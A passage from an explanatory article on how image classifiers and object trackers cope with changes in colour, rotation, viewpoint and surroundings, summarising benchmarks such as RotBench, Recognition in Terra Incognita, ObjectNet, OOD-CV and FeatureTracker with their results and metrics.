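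Colour-equivariant networks have an architecture designed to handle colour changes. If a layer contains a filter for red petals, the network also applies green and blue versions of it, made by exchanging the colour channels. A red flower might produce responses of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 from the red, green and blue versions. If hue rotation turns the flower green, the responses become 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, which are the same numbers in a different order. The network therefore has to learn the petal's shape only once, even if every training flower was red.

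If the last layer takes the largest of the three responses, it gets 0.9 for both flowers and ignores their colour, which is called colour invariance. If it keeps the order of the responses, it can recognise the petal in any of the three colours and still tell the colours apart. Using three versions of each filter requires more computation. The design is exact only for the hue steps its designers chose, and it does not help with shadows or sensor noise.

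The main objection to ignoring colour is that the correct label sometimes depends on it. Close-ups of red and green traffic lights, for example, differ in little else. If random hue changes turn a red light green but keep the label "stop", the network trains on a wrong label. Smaller changes would allow for faded lenses and different cameras without turning red into green. An equivariant network that keeps the order of its responses also preserves the distinction between red and green.

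Medical-imaging models rely heavily on colour, but it is harder to decide whether they should. The colour of a tissue sample can carry information about disease, but it can also vary with the stain or scanner that a hospital uses. A network trained without colour might miss evidence of disease, while one trained with it might learn to recognise the hospital, as the pneumonia classifier did. Testing on samples from a new hospital, with and without colour, would help developers decide.

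## Can models recognise rotated objects and unusual viewpoints?

Rotation moves an object's parts around the picture, unlike a change in colour or lighting. It may also hide some of those parts, including the ones that identify the object.

### Turning the picture, the object or the camera

Rotating a square digital image by 90 degrees rearranges the pixels without losing any, so a program can undo it exactly. Most other rotations lose a little detail because the program has to estimate values that fall between pixels, and they may also cut off the corners.

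Turning an object in three dimensions usually hides some surfaces and reveals others. For example, turning a mug until its handle is at the back hides the handle completely. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) rendered a hammerhead shark in poses that hide its head. Their best network classified it as another kind of shark, and they expect a person would make the same mistake.

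Moving the camera around an object hides and reveals surfaces just as turning the object does, but it also changes the background. Turning the object changes which side a fixed lamp lights, while moving the camera does not. Rolling the camera about its line of sight only rotates the image.

A model may fail to recognise a rotated object because the visible parts are in an unfamiliar arrangement, or because the image no longer shows enough to identify the object. Testing people on the same images helps to distinguish these causes.

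### Random poses of familiar objects

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier from Google, on 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles, rendered on a plain background. The classifier named the objects correctly in 83% of ordinary views. In random poses, its median accuracy across the objects was 3.09%.

That figure reflects more than rotation. The random poses also varied the object's position and distance, and most of the correct answers came from objects close to the camera. The effect of small turns is clearer evidence of a problem with rotation, because a change of about 8 to 10 degrees around one axis could cause an error.

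ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, also failed on 99.4% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong. This overlap is not very informative, because a network that failed on 97% of all random poses would fail on about 97% of those poses by chance.

### How many views does a network need?

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, controlled which views each network was trained on. They arranged their images in a grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. One dataset, Biased-Cars, contains rendered street scenes with five car models and five ranges of viewing angle, for 25 combinations. Another contains photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle on a turntable, taken from six directions, for 36 combinations.

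The team held back one combination from each row and column for the test, which made five for the cars and six for the toys. A network might train on a Ford Thunderbird seen from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer seen from the side, and then have to recognise a Thunderbird from the side. The networks had no pretraining and had to name both the category and the viewpoint.

The researchers varied the number of combinations in training but kept the total number of images fixed, at 3,400 for the cars, so more combinations meant fewer images of each. As the number of combinations increased, accuracy on unseen combinations rose substantially on every dataset, while accuracy on familiar ones fell somewhat.

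Extra combinations of car model and angle more likely help by weakening the spurious correlation between the two than by bringing the training angles closer to the test angles. When Madan and colleagues started with the angles nearest the test angles and added ever more distant ones, accuracy still rose.

Separate networks for naming the car and the angle also did much better on unseen combinations than a network with shared layers, although the shared design did as well or slightly better on familiar ones. Madan and colleagues suggest that naming the car requires a network to ignore the angle, and vice versa, but shared layers have to keep information about both.

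### Larger networks and larger training sets

By 2022, the best networks handled unusual poses much better than Inception-v3 had. Abbas and Deny tested 38 networks on 17 rendered objects, rotating them around one axis at a time. Accuracy was on average 29.5 points lower than on nearly upright views. A version of Noisy Student EfficientNet trained on about 300 million images had the smallest drop, at 14.5 points. Training set size was not the only factor, since a network trained on 3.6 billion images did worse.

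All the networks performed worst when an object was rotated about 90 degrees out of the picture plane. Most did only slightly better when it was rotated within the plane, which hides no part of the object, so hidden parts cannot explain most of the drop in performance.

The background also mattered. Weaker networks did better when only the object was rotated than when the whole image was, apparently because the upright background helped them. The best networks did worse when only the object was rotated, perhaps because an upside-down truck on an upright street is stranger than a photograph turned upside down.

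Combining changes lowered accuracy further. When objects were rotated around three axes and resized, the best network scored only 75%. For most networks, accuracy on both changes together was close to the accuracy for rotation multiplied by the accuracy for size. By that rule, a network that scored 80% on rotated objects and 90% on resized ones would score 72% on objects with both changes.

Accuracy fell less on real videos than on rendered poses. On frames filmed by people walking around everyday objects, it was on average 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories in ImageNet-V2. The two results are consistent, because people who walk around a chair rarely film it from underneath.

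### People with more and less time

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, showed people and models the same 147 rendered images of 51 objects. Each image came with two possible names, so guessing would score 50%. Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds, and another twelve saw it for 150 milliseconds. Flickering coloured squares followed each image to interrupt further processing. Everyone then repeated the task without a time limit and took about two seconds per image.

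| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The image-only networks kept only about a third of their advantage over guessing. People with enough time kept all of theirs, so the images contained enough information to do the task.

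The choice of images exaggerates the gap between people and networks. Ollikka and colleagues used a Noisy Student EfficientNet to find poses, and it had misclassified nearly half of the unusual ones they chose. The five other networks averaged 54.2% on those poses and 80.0% on the ones it had classified correctly, where people scored nearly 100%. A clear gap therefore remains after excluding the images chosen because a network failed on them.

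Viewing time matters, since accuracy on unusual poses rose by almost 19 points between 40 and 150 milliseconds. Accuracy rose further when viewing time was unlimited, but this is harder to interpret because people could then see the two names alongside the image and had already glimpsed it once. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain needs time to gather evidence or to send signals back to earlier stages of vision. The image-only networks process each picture in a fixed number of steps, so they cannot take longer over a hard one.

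When limited to 40 milliseconds, people were about as accurate as networks but made different mistakes. Networks labelled a stretcher a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, while most people could tell from its overall structure that it wasn't one. People struggled with a jellyfish, whose general shape could also be that of a lampshade, while the networks named it correctly, perhaps from its fine pattern. This agrees with the silhouette experiments described earlier, in which people made better use of an object's overall shape.

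Two versions of Gemini nearly matched people in 2024, so not every model fails on unusual poses. Ollikka and colleagues could not tell whether Gemini did well because it compared the two names with the image in a way that resembles human reasoning or because it was trained on different data.

### RotBench: which way up is the picture?

A model can recognise a rotated object without knowing how far it has been turned. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tests whether vision-language models can tell if a picture has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees anticlockwise. It has a set of 300 pictures and a harder set of 50, with each picture shown in all four orientations. The team cropped the pictures to squares so that their proportions could not reveal the answer, and shuffled the order of the options.

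The following scores are for the harder set, where guessing would score 25%.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96% | 38% | 48% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

With 50 pictures per angle, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the order of the leading models at 90 and 270 degrees is uncertain, though the overall pattern is clear. On the larger set, GPT-4o scored 69% at 90 degrees and 19% at 270, which suggests that it usually answered "90" when a picture lay on its side.

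The human scores come from three computer science students, one of them an author of the benchmark. The team discarded pictures that at least two of the three got wrong, but there were only two of these, too few to explain a gap this large. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well models released in 2026 do.

Confusing left with right explains only part of the problem. Niu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to reason step by step about pictures turned on their side. When they told it that a picture was sideways and asked only for the direction, it was right 78% of the time. When it had to choose from all four orientations, it averaged 55% on those pictures, so it must also have mistaken some of them for upright or upside-down ones.

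Most attempts to improve accuracy on rotated pictures failed. Giving models captions, object outlines, depth maps and lists of spatial relations did not consistently help. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 63% to 88% at 90 degrees but lowered it from 19% to 3% at 270. Showing Qwen2.5-VL up to 40 solved examples did not reliably help either. Further training on 1,000 other photographs raised its accuracy on upside-down pictures to about 80%, but at 90 and 270 degrees each gain at one angle came with a loss at the other.

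Some reasoning models did better when they were shown four copies of the picture, each rotated by a different amount, and told to start from the most familiar one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 71% at 90 degrees and 74% at 270 degrees. The score for o3 rose to 75% at 270 degrees but fell to 31% at 90 degrees.

A voting method worked better for GPT-4o. A program rotates the picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, gets the model's estimate of each copy's rotation separately, subtracts the added rotation from each estimate and takes the majority answer. For example, if the original is rotated by 270 degrees, the copy rotated by a further 90 is upright. The correct estimate for that copy is 0, and subtracting 90 gives −90, which is the same as 270. With this method, GPT-4o scored between 80% and 88% at every angle, and Qwen2.5-VL scored between 52% and 56%.

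Niu and colleagues point out that voting needs four calls to the model and a short list of possible angles, but real pictures can tilt by any amount. When the team rotated pictures by random angles and asked the models to estimate the angle, GPT-4o was off by 61 degrees on average and Qwen2.5-VL by 89, compared with 90 for random guessing.

### Invariance and equivariance

Naming an object and naming its orientation make opposite demands on a model. Let x be an image, g a rotation, and f the function that the model computes. The function is invariant to g if

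f(gx) = f(x),

so that turning the image does not change the output. It is equivariant if

f(gx) = ρ(g) f(x),

where ρ(g) is a fixed rule for how the output changes when the image turns. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) leaves the output alone.

Suppose an image has four pixels, with brightness 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. A quarter turn anticlockwise puts 2 and 4 in the top row and 1 and 3 in the bottom row. The total brightness is still 10, so it is invariant under this rotation.

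Now let f list the sums along the top, left, bottom and right edges. It gives (3, 4, 7, 6) before the turn and (6, 3, 4, 7) after it. The turn moves each sum one place along the list, except the last, which moves to the front. This happens for any four brightness values, so f is equivariant, and ρ(g) is the shift by one place. As with the colour filters described earlier, keeping only the largest sum, here 7, makes the output invariant.

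A perfectly invariant model would do no better than guessing on RotBench, because it would give the same answer for all four orientations of a picture and be right for only one. An equivariant output changes with the input's orientation, and the voting method makes the output equivariant without changing the model. Turning the input by another 90 degrees adds 90 degrees to every corrected vote, and therefore to the result. Apart from ties and random variation in the answers, accuracy must then be the same at all four angles, which explains why voting evened out the scores even for a weak model.

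### Built-in symmetry or rotated training images?

A rotation-equivariant network applies each filter in four orientations, just as a colour-equivariant network applies each filter in several colours. With suitable layers, the equation holds exactly for quarter turns, for every image and before any training. It holds only approximately for angles in between, because of the pixel grid. The designer also has to choose the right symmetry, because a digit reader that is completely invariant to half turns could not tell a 6 from a 9.

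Training on rotated copies works with any architecture and any angle, but it guarantees nothing about new images, because it only rewards the network for correct answers on those copies. Noisy Student, which was trained on rotated images, was very robust in Abbas and Deny's tests when the whole picture was rotated. It was less robust when the object was rotated against a fixed background, and least robust when the object was rotated out of the image plane.

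Neither approach can supply the hidden side of an object. Two boxes can have the same front view x but different back views, for example if only one has a handle on the back. No operation g on images can turn x into both back views, so the equations above cannot describe the change from front to back as an operation on the picture. Madan and colleagues also tested two networks with built-in symmetry, and these too did better on unseen combinations when they had trained on more combinations.

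Information about hidden sides has to come from other pictures or from 3D models, and it may not carry over from one object to another. Alcorn and colleagues added renderings of their 30 objects in difficult poses to the training images, but this did not help much with other objects of the same classes. The task in the car experiment was easier because the networks had trained on the same car models from other angles and on other cars from the test angle. If the hidden part is the only one that separates two categories, as with the hammerhead's head, training cannot recover it from that picture.

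## Do models recognise objects in unfamiliar surroundings?

Most photographs of an object also show its surroundings, and a model can learn to use them as evidence, as the classifier described earlier did when it told cows from camels by the landscape. The same can happen with wildlife cameras. If most of the animals photographed by one camera are coyotes, the bushes in its view are good evidence that an animal is a coyote, but only at that camera.

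### The same species at new locations

Camera traps are fixed cameras that take pictures when heat or movement triggers them, so the background hardly changes at any one location and no photographer chooses the light or the angle. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 such images from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They kept to one region so that the same species would appear throughout.

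"Recognition in Terra Incognita" trained the image classifier Inception-v3 on pictures of animals taken at ten locations on even-numbered days. It then tested the classifier on pictures taken at the same locations on odd-numbered days and on pictures from nine new locations. The table shows the share of animals the classifier misidentified.

| Input | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
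|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping away most of the background cut the gap in error between familiar and new locations from 22 points to 11. This suggests that the background caused much of the gap, although cropping also enlarges a small or distant animal, which helps at both kinds of location. The error at new locations was still more than twice the error at familiar ones. The crops kept some background around the animal, and the cameras also differed in angle and lighting; some used infrared and others a white flash.

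The two test sets had a similar overall mix of species, so species mix probably does not explain the gap. A shortage of pictures from the same cameras does not explain it either. The network's accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

Finding animals generalised better to new locations than naming them did. Beery and colleagues measured detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which rises when a detector finds more animals and falls when it raises false alarms. mAP fell from about 77% at familiar locations to about 71% at new ones. The cameras took a burst of up to five pictures each time they were triggered. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers used only the detector's most confident result from each burst.

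### From one study to a standard test

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with distribution shifts that occur in practice, turned this experiment into a standard test. Its wildlife dataset, iWildCam2020-wilds, has 182 species. Models train on pictures from more than 200 camera traps and then identify animals in pictures from other cameras.

The score is macro F1. For each species, precision P is the share of the model's answers naming that species that are right, and recall R is the share of that species' pictures that the model names correctly. The two combine as

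F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and macro F1 is the plain average over species. A rare species counts as much as a common one, because conservationists often care most about rare animals. A model can therefore name most pictures correctly and still have a low score.

*WILDS ICML*, a set of conference slides about the benchmark by Kundaje, Haque and colleagues, gives a score of 31.0% for unseen cameras. The highest score listed on Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a web page that collects published results, is 46.0%, for FLYP, a 2022 method for fine-tuning models such as CLIP. Ordinary fine-tuning of a similarly large network scored 41.4%, so larger networks and better pretraining probably account for most of the improvement. These figures are second-hand, and the newest entries on the page date from 2023, so 46.0% may no longer be the record.

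Small differences in iWildCam scores are not very reliable. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports only a weak correlation between validation and test scores on this dataset, so a developer who picks the version of a model with the best validation score may not get the one that does best on the test cameras.

Recent wildlife systems often find animals and identify their species in separate steps. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes one such system, DeepFaune-SSA, which uses MegaDetector to find the animals and a classifier to identify them. The system identified the species correctly in 90.1% of images from datasets outside its training distribution. Its accuracy ranged only from 89.4% to 91.3% across desert, savanna and woodland, which suggests that it does not depend on the background of any one habitat.

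The drop in performance caused by the shift is harder to determine. The classifier alone had a macro F1 of 99.1% on cropped images of animals from familiar data, while the whole system had 90.2% on the unfamiliar datasets. This difference includes the effect of adding the detector, which missed the animal in 1.6% of the unfamiliar images. DeepFaune-SSA's scores are also not comparable with those on iWildCam, because the species and pictures differ.

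### ObjectNet and the dispute over its drop

Andrei Barbu and colleagues designed ObjectNet, published in 2019, to break the usual links between household objects and their surroundings. They paid people to photograph objects in their own homes. For each picture, they specified the room, the camera's viewpoint and the object's rotation, so a worker might have to lay a chair on its side in a bedroom and photograph it from above. They chose these conditions at random, so the room gave little indication of what the object was.

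The collection has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. The ImageNet classifiers of the time scored 40 to 45 points lower on these shared categories than on ImageNet itself. This drop combines the effects of room, viewpoint and rotation with those of any differences in the objects and cameras.

In 2020, Ali Borji argued that the test procedure had exaggerated the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet. Many of the photographs show several objects but have only one label, so a classifier that names the lamp in a picture labelled "alarm clock" is marked wrong. When Borji cropped the pictures to the labelled object, he recovered roughly 10 to 15 points of the published drop, though he agreed that a large drop remained. Cropping removes distracting surroundings as well as competing objects, so some of the recovered points may reflect the weakness ObjectNet was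 meant to expose.

Later models did much better. In 2021, OpenAI reported 72.3% for its best version of CLIP, compared with 32.6% for a conventional network with the same accuracy on ImageNet. Google reported 82.7% for a model called CoCa in 2022.

Scores from different studies can differ widely, however. Leinberger (2026) tested 28 model configurations on ObjectNet for a master's thesis at the University of Bamberg, *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*. The best, DINOv3-L, scored 35.0%, and a large CLIP model scored 32.7%. Leinberger compared each picture's encoding with those of ImageNet photographs and took a vote among the nearest ones, rather than using CLIP's usual text prompts. The 40-point difference between the two CLIP results is probably due more to such choices than to the models, so the thesis is not evidence that newer models have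 got worse.

### Which change costs most?

ObjectNet combines several changes, so it can't be used to rank their effects. In *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) tried to separate such effects using real photographs of ten kinds of rigid object. They searched the web with phrases such as "car+hotdog" and kept pictures in which one property was unusual and the others resembled the training images. The properties were the object's shape, pose and texture, its surroundings ("context") and the weather. They collected 2,632 such images. They also split an existing dataset by pose and by shape, so that the training and test values did not overlap.

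The team trained separate networks to name objects, find them, and estimate their orientation. Naming is scored by accuracy, finding by mean average precision (mAP), and orientation by the share of estimates within 30 degrees of the correct one. The last five columns show how many points each score drops under each change.

| Task | Familiar conditions | Shape | Pose | Texture | Context | Weather |
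|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 85.2% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 16.0 |
| Find the object | 72.6% | 11.0 | 10.2 | 16.3 | 37.0 | 21.9 |
| Estimate its 3D orientation | 62.4% | 18.9 | 17.2 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 12.9 |

Unfamiliar weather hurt performance most when models named objects, unfamiliar surroundings when they found them, and unfamiliar shapes when they estimated their orientation. It makes sense that a new shape or pose disrupts an estimate of orientation, which relies on the object's geometry.

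Zhao and colleagues conclude from the classifier's small loss in new surroundings that it relied little on context. But they had cropped every picture to the object for the classifier, while the detector received the whole scene. The 6.5-point loss therefore measures the effect of whatever background remained in the crop. It does not contradict the much larger losses on whole camera-trap images, or show how the five changes would rank by the loss they cause the classifier on uncropped photographs.

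New surroundings hurt classification more than detection in the camera-trap experiment, but they hurt detection far more in OOD-CV. The two studies differed in the kind of change as well as in cropping. A coyote in front of a new bush is still in a plausible place, whereas OOD-CV's images came from deliberate searches for objects in unusual surroundings.

AugMix, an augmentation method that mixes each training picture with heavily altered copies of itself, raised naming accuracy from 69.2% to 75.2% in unfamiliar weather and from 78.7% to 82.6% in unfamiliar surroundings. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points for new shapes and 0.5 points for new poses; altering a picture's colours and textures does not show the network any new geometry.

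All these networks date from 2021 or earlier. Leinberger's thesis contains a more recent ranking, based on 3D objects rendered in Unreal Engine. The table gives the difference between the easiest and hardest setting of each factor for two encoders, DINOv2-L (a large encoder trained without labels) and ResNet-50 (an older convolutional network).

| Factor | Settings | DINOv2-L | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
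| Camera position | 5 | 25.6 points | 16.7 points |
| Material | 6 | 21.3 points | 15.6 points |
| Background | 6 | 7.5 points | 14.4 points |
| Lighting | 6 | 4.4 points | 11.3 points |
| Fog | 2 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |

DINOv2-L's accuracy fell most when the camera looked down from above, where it was 18.1%, compared with 43.8% from the front. Changing the background affected DINOv2-L much less than ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell from 18.8% on the default background to 7.5% in a living room. Fine-tuning DINOv2-L on ImageNet's labels made it more sensitive to background, increasing the range of its accuracy across backgrounds from 7.5 to 14.4 percentage points.

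The order of the smaller effects is uncertain. Each setting had 160 images, and at accuracies near 40%, six independent samples of that size would typically span about 10 percentage points by chance alone. Using the same objects in every setting reduces this noise but does not remove it. The order also depends on which settings Leinberger chose, and a stranger background or a milder change of camera position could alter it. Fog slightly raised accuracy for both encoders, so this version of fog was evidently not a severe test.

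### Several changes at once

Zhao and colleagues also tested pictures with two unusual properties. In the naming task, a new pose and new surroundings together lowered the score by 24.5 points, 6.6 more than the sum of their separate losses. The figures below show this extra loss for every pair in their results, calculated the same way. A negative number means that the two properties together lowered the score by less than the sum of their separate losses.

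| Combination | Naming | Finding | Estimating orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and texture | 1.4 | 4.1 | −0.6 |
| Shape and context | 3.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Shape and weather | 6.0 | 9.0 | 0.8 |
| Pose and texture | 2.9 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Pose and context | 6.6 | −0.7 | 3.9 |
| Pose and weather | 8.0 | 10.7 | 4.2 |

Zhao and colleagues describe such amplification as a general effect across all three tasks. Their results support this for 12 of the 18 combinations, but in the other six the extra loss is within one point of zero. In the object-finding task, new surroundings alone caused such a large loss that a new shape or pose added only its usual loss. Bad weather combined with an unusual pose consistently caused a larger loss than the separate results would predict, which matters for a car that has to detect an overturned vehicle in snow.

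Leinberger tested only colour and camera position in combination. With the original surfaces, DINOv2-L scored 43.8% from the front and 18.1% from above. With plain plastic colours, its average scores were similar, at 45.2% from the front and 16.9% from above. Recolouring therefore barely worsened the effect of the unusual viewpoint. The thesis does not show what happens when the background changes as well.

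### Do benchmark scores predict results in the field?

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (*PLOS Biology*) that models generally do not recognise objects in unfamiliar surroundings. They reason that camera trap images can combine distance, angle, background and other species in too many ways for any test set to cover, so a model's error rate in use may differ from its error rate on the test set. They consider most current measures of transferability severely misleading outside tightly constrained tasks.

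One network was trained on more than 3 million wildlife pictures from 18 American studies. It was about 97% accurate within its training domain, but its accuracy on other datasets from the same region fell as low as about 36%. In work on bird flocks, the models with the best computer-vision scores did not give the most accurate results when researchers checked them by hand.

*BioBench* (2025) tested 46 models on nine ecological tasks, including iWildCam. Accuracy on ImageNet explained only 34% of the variation in their scores on these tasks. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better, but ranking by ImageNet accuracy put 30% of the models above 75% accuracy in the wrong order.

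The article by O'Shea-Wheller and Murray is a Perspective that argues from existing studies and reports no new experiment. Its camera-trap example dates from 2020, and 36% was the worst result rather than a typical one. The result is strong evidence against relying on in-distribution scores, but because it came from testing the network on other labelled datasets, it also shows that an out-of-distribution test can reveal a failure before anyone uses the system in the field. DeepFaune-SSA's similar accuracy in three habitats is another reason to think such tests can be informative.

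O'Shea-Wheller and Murray recommend that researchers publish their test images and state the conditions under which a score should hold. They also want users to try models on their own labelled images, for example through online preview tools. A modest sample can expose a serious failure. With 200 independent images and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. Pictures from one camera are not independent, because a burst may show the same animal in front of the same bush five times. A sample spread over many cameras is therefore a better guide to accuracy at a new location than a sample of the same size from one camera.

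## Do trackers follow objects whose appearance changes?

An object tracker has to keep following the same object even if it changes colour, turns around or comes apart during the video.

### How a tracker works

A person or another program marks the target in the first frame, and the tracker stores an encoding of its appearance. In each new frame, the tracker searches near the target's last position for the region that best matches this stored appearance. It may update the stored appearance with the new view. Many trackers also estimate the target's speed and direction, and favour regions near its predicted position.

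Updating a tracker's memory of the target helps when the target's appearance changes gradually. But if the tracker picks a lookalike in one frame and stores that view, it will probably keep following the lookalike.

Suppose the target is a red ball that starts at position 0 and rolls right at 10 pixels per frame. A blue ball starts at position 100 and rolls left at the same speed. Over ten frames, the red ball gradually turns blue and the blue ball turns red. They meet at position 50, where both are purple, and one frame later they are at positions 60 and 40 and still almost identical. A tracker that kept its original memory of a red ball will follow the wrong one, which is now slightly redder, while a tracker that updated its memory to a purple ball will find that both match. The tracker can use motion to identify the target, because a ball rolling right at 10 pixels per frame should now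 be at 60.

People seem to use both appearance and motion to track objects. *Tracking Objects That Change in Appearance with Phase Synchrony* (Muzellec, Linsley and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people re-identify distinctive objects by their appearance and rely on motion when several objects look alike.

### Scores for tracking

Most tracking scores start from overlap, also known as intersection over union (IoU). For a predicted region A and a true region B,

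overlap = area of (A ∩ B) / area of (A ∪ B).

If both regions are squares 10 pixels wide and the prediction is 5 pixels too far to the right, they share 50 of the 150 pixels they cover together, so the overlap is 0.33.

- **The success curve** shows the share of frames whose overlap exceeds a threshold, as the threshold rises from 0 to 1. The area under the curve equals the average overlap. With overlaps of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 in four frames, the curve stands at 50% for a threshold of 0.5, and the area under it is 0.5.
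- **Precision** in single-object tracking is the share of frames in which the predicted centre lies within a set distance of the true centre, often 20 pixels. It differs from the precision in an F1 score. The misplaced square above would pass, although it covers only half of the target.
- **Identity errors** occur when a tracker that follows several objects confuses one with another.

Multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA) combines identity errors with two other kinds of mistake:

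MOTA = 1 − (misses + false positives + identity switches) / object appearances.

Four objects that each appear in ten frames make 40 appearances. If a tracker makes 3 misses, 5 false positives and 2 identity switches, it has 10 errors, so its MOTA is 1 − 10/40, or 75%. MOTA can fall below zero because there is no limit on the number of false positives.

MOTA penalises identity errors lightly. If two of the four objects swap labels in the fifth frame and never swap back, the swap counts as two errors and MOTA is still 95%. For a single target, overlap is stricter because it drops to zero and stays there once the tracker has moved to a separate lookalike.

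### Changing colour, size and orientation

Weis, Chitta and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences*, tested four models that learn to divide a video into objects without labels. All four did well when objects changed colour, but three did much worse when objects rotated. Each model has a fixed number of slots, and each slot should hold the outline and a description of one object. The models learn by rebuilding the video from their slots.

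The training set had 10,000 short videos of one to four plain shapes moving over a plain background. Colour, size and orientation differed between shapes but stayed constant within each video. In the three shifted test sets, shapes gradually changed hue, grew or shrank, or rotated by 5 to 40 degrees per frame. Almost any single frame from these tests could have occurred in training, so the tests differed from training mainly in how the shapes changed between frames.

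The table gives MOTA. For the last column, the team retrained the models on videos that included all three changes.

| Model | No change | Colour | Size | Rotation | Rotation, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViMON | 86.8% | 87.4% | 61.4% | −10.4% | 78.7% |
| OP3 | 91.7% | 90.8% | 87.0% | 54.7% | 74.5% |
| SCALOR | 74.1% | 75.5% | 68.1% | 46.5% | 61.6% |
| TBA | 54.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 52.4% | −7.5% |

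Colour change lowered no score by more than a point. TBA also seems to withstand rotation, but it already scored poorly without it, and its scores varied so much between training runs that a moderate drop would be hard to detect.

Weis and colleagues call the colour result surprising. A likely explanation is that the models used colour to separate objects within a frame rather than to recognise them in the next one. A shape that slowly changes hue usually still stands out from the background and its neighbours. Another of their tests supports this explanation, since MOTA fell to 51.5% for OP3 and 72.2% for ViMON when all the shapes in a video had the same colour.

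Rotation changes an object's outline instead. ViMON predicts each object's outline in the next frame and uses the prediction to find the object, but no object rotated in its training videos. Changes in size, which also alter the outline, lowered its score by 25 points. Under rotation, the share of shapes that ViMON found in at least 80% of their frames fell from 86% to 40%, so its main problem was outlining the shapes rather than confusing them with one another. ViMON recovered after retraining on new videos, which suggests that the problem came more from the original training videos than from the design. TBA failed to learn from the new videos at all.

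These models were far from handling real scenes. The team also filled the shapes and background with pieces of photographs and trained new versions of the models on the result. ViMON, OP3 and SCALOR then scored between −86% and −110%, although people could easily see the shapes move.

### FeatureTracker: unseen colours and irregular paths

Muzellec and colleagues built FeatureTracker, a test in which colour caused much more trouble. Each video has 32 frames of 32 × 32 pixels and shows a target among ten other objects. The target starts in a red square, and the viewer must say whether the target or another object ends up in a blue square. Random guessing would score 50%.

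In the training videos, the objects' colours changed smoothly within half of the colour wheel, and their shapes grew. The models trained on 100,000 such videos, while people recruited online had 20 practice videos. Seven of the ten test conditions vary which colours and shapes appear and whether they change.

| Condition | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar colours and shapes | 82% and 92% (two groups) | most matched or beat the first group |
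| Unseen shapes, which shrink | 81% | much as with familiar shapes |
| Unseen colours | 84% | near chance, except the CV-RNN |
| Unseen colours and shapes | 86% | near chance, except the CV-RNN |
| Constant colour, changing shape | 89% | only the CV-RNN within the human range |
| Constant shape, changing colour | 86% | only the CV-RNN within the human range |
| Identical green squares | 79% | only the CV-RNN within the human range |

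The CV-RNN, a network that Muzellec and colleagues designed for this task, did significantly better than the other models on unseen colours but did not reach human accuracy. The two groups of people differed by 10 points on familiar videos, so small differences between conditions mean little. People's score for identical green squares is more informative, because appearance could not help them and they must have relied on motion.

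The other three conditions make the colour changes irregular, the paths irregular, or both. Irregular colour changes did not affect people, but irregular paths lowered their accuracy. Most models lost a lot of accuracy when colours changed irregularly, which suggests that they had been following colour. The CV-RNN, like people, depended more on smooth motion.

The near-chance scores on unseen colours are consistent with the 2020 result. Weis and colleagues drew their training colours from the full range, so a changing shape only took on familiar colours. FeatureTracker's training videos included colour change but left out half of the colours. Models can therefore handle a target that changes colour and still fail when the colours are new.

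Part of this failure happens before any tracking. Muzellec and colleagues trained the first layer of the CV-RNN on the full range of colours, froze it, and trained the rest as before. This improved accuracy on unseen colours, and also helped an ordinary recurrent network. The original first layers had probably never learned to represent the missing colours properly.

### What phase synchrony adds

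The CV-RNN represents an object's appearance separately from its identity. Units in its attention module produce complex numbers of the form r e^(iθ). The magnitude r represents how strongly a feature such as "red" is present, and the phase θ tags the object that has the feature. When the target turns from red to green, activity moves from one set of units to another, but the tag can stay the same. This idea comes from a disputed neuroscience theory that the brain groups an object's features by making the neurons that represent them fire in time with each other.

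An extra training term teaches the network to use these tags. It divides each frame into three groups, namely the target, the other objects and the background, and penalises

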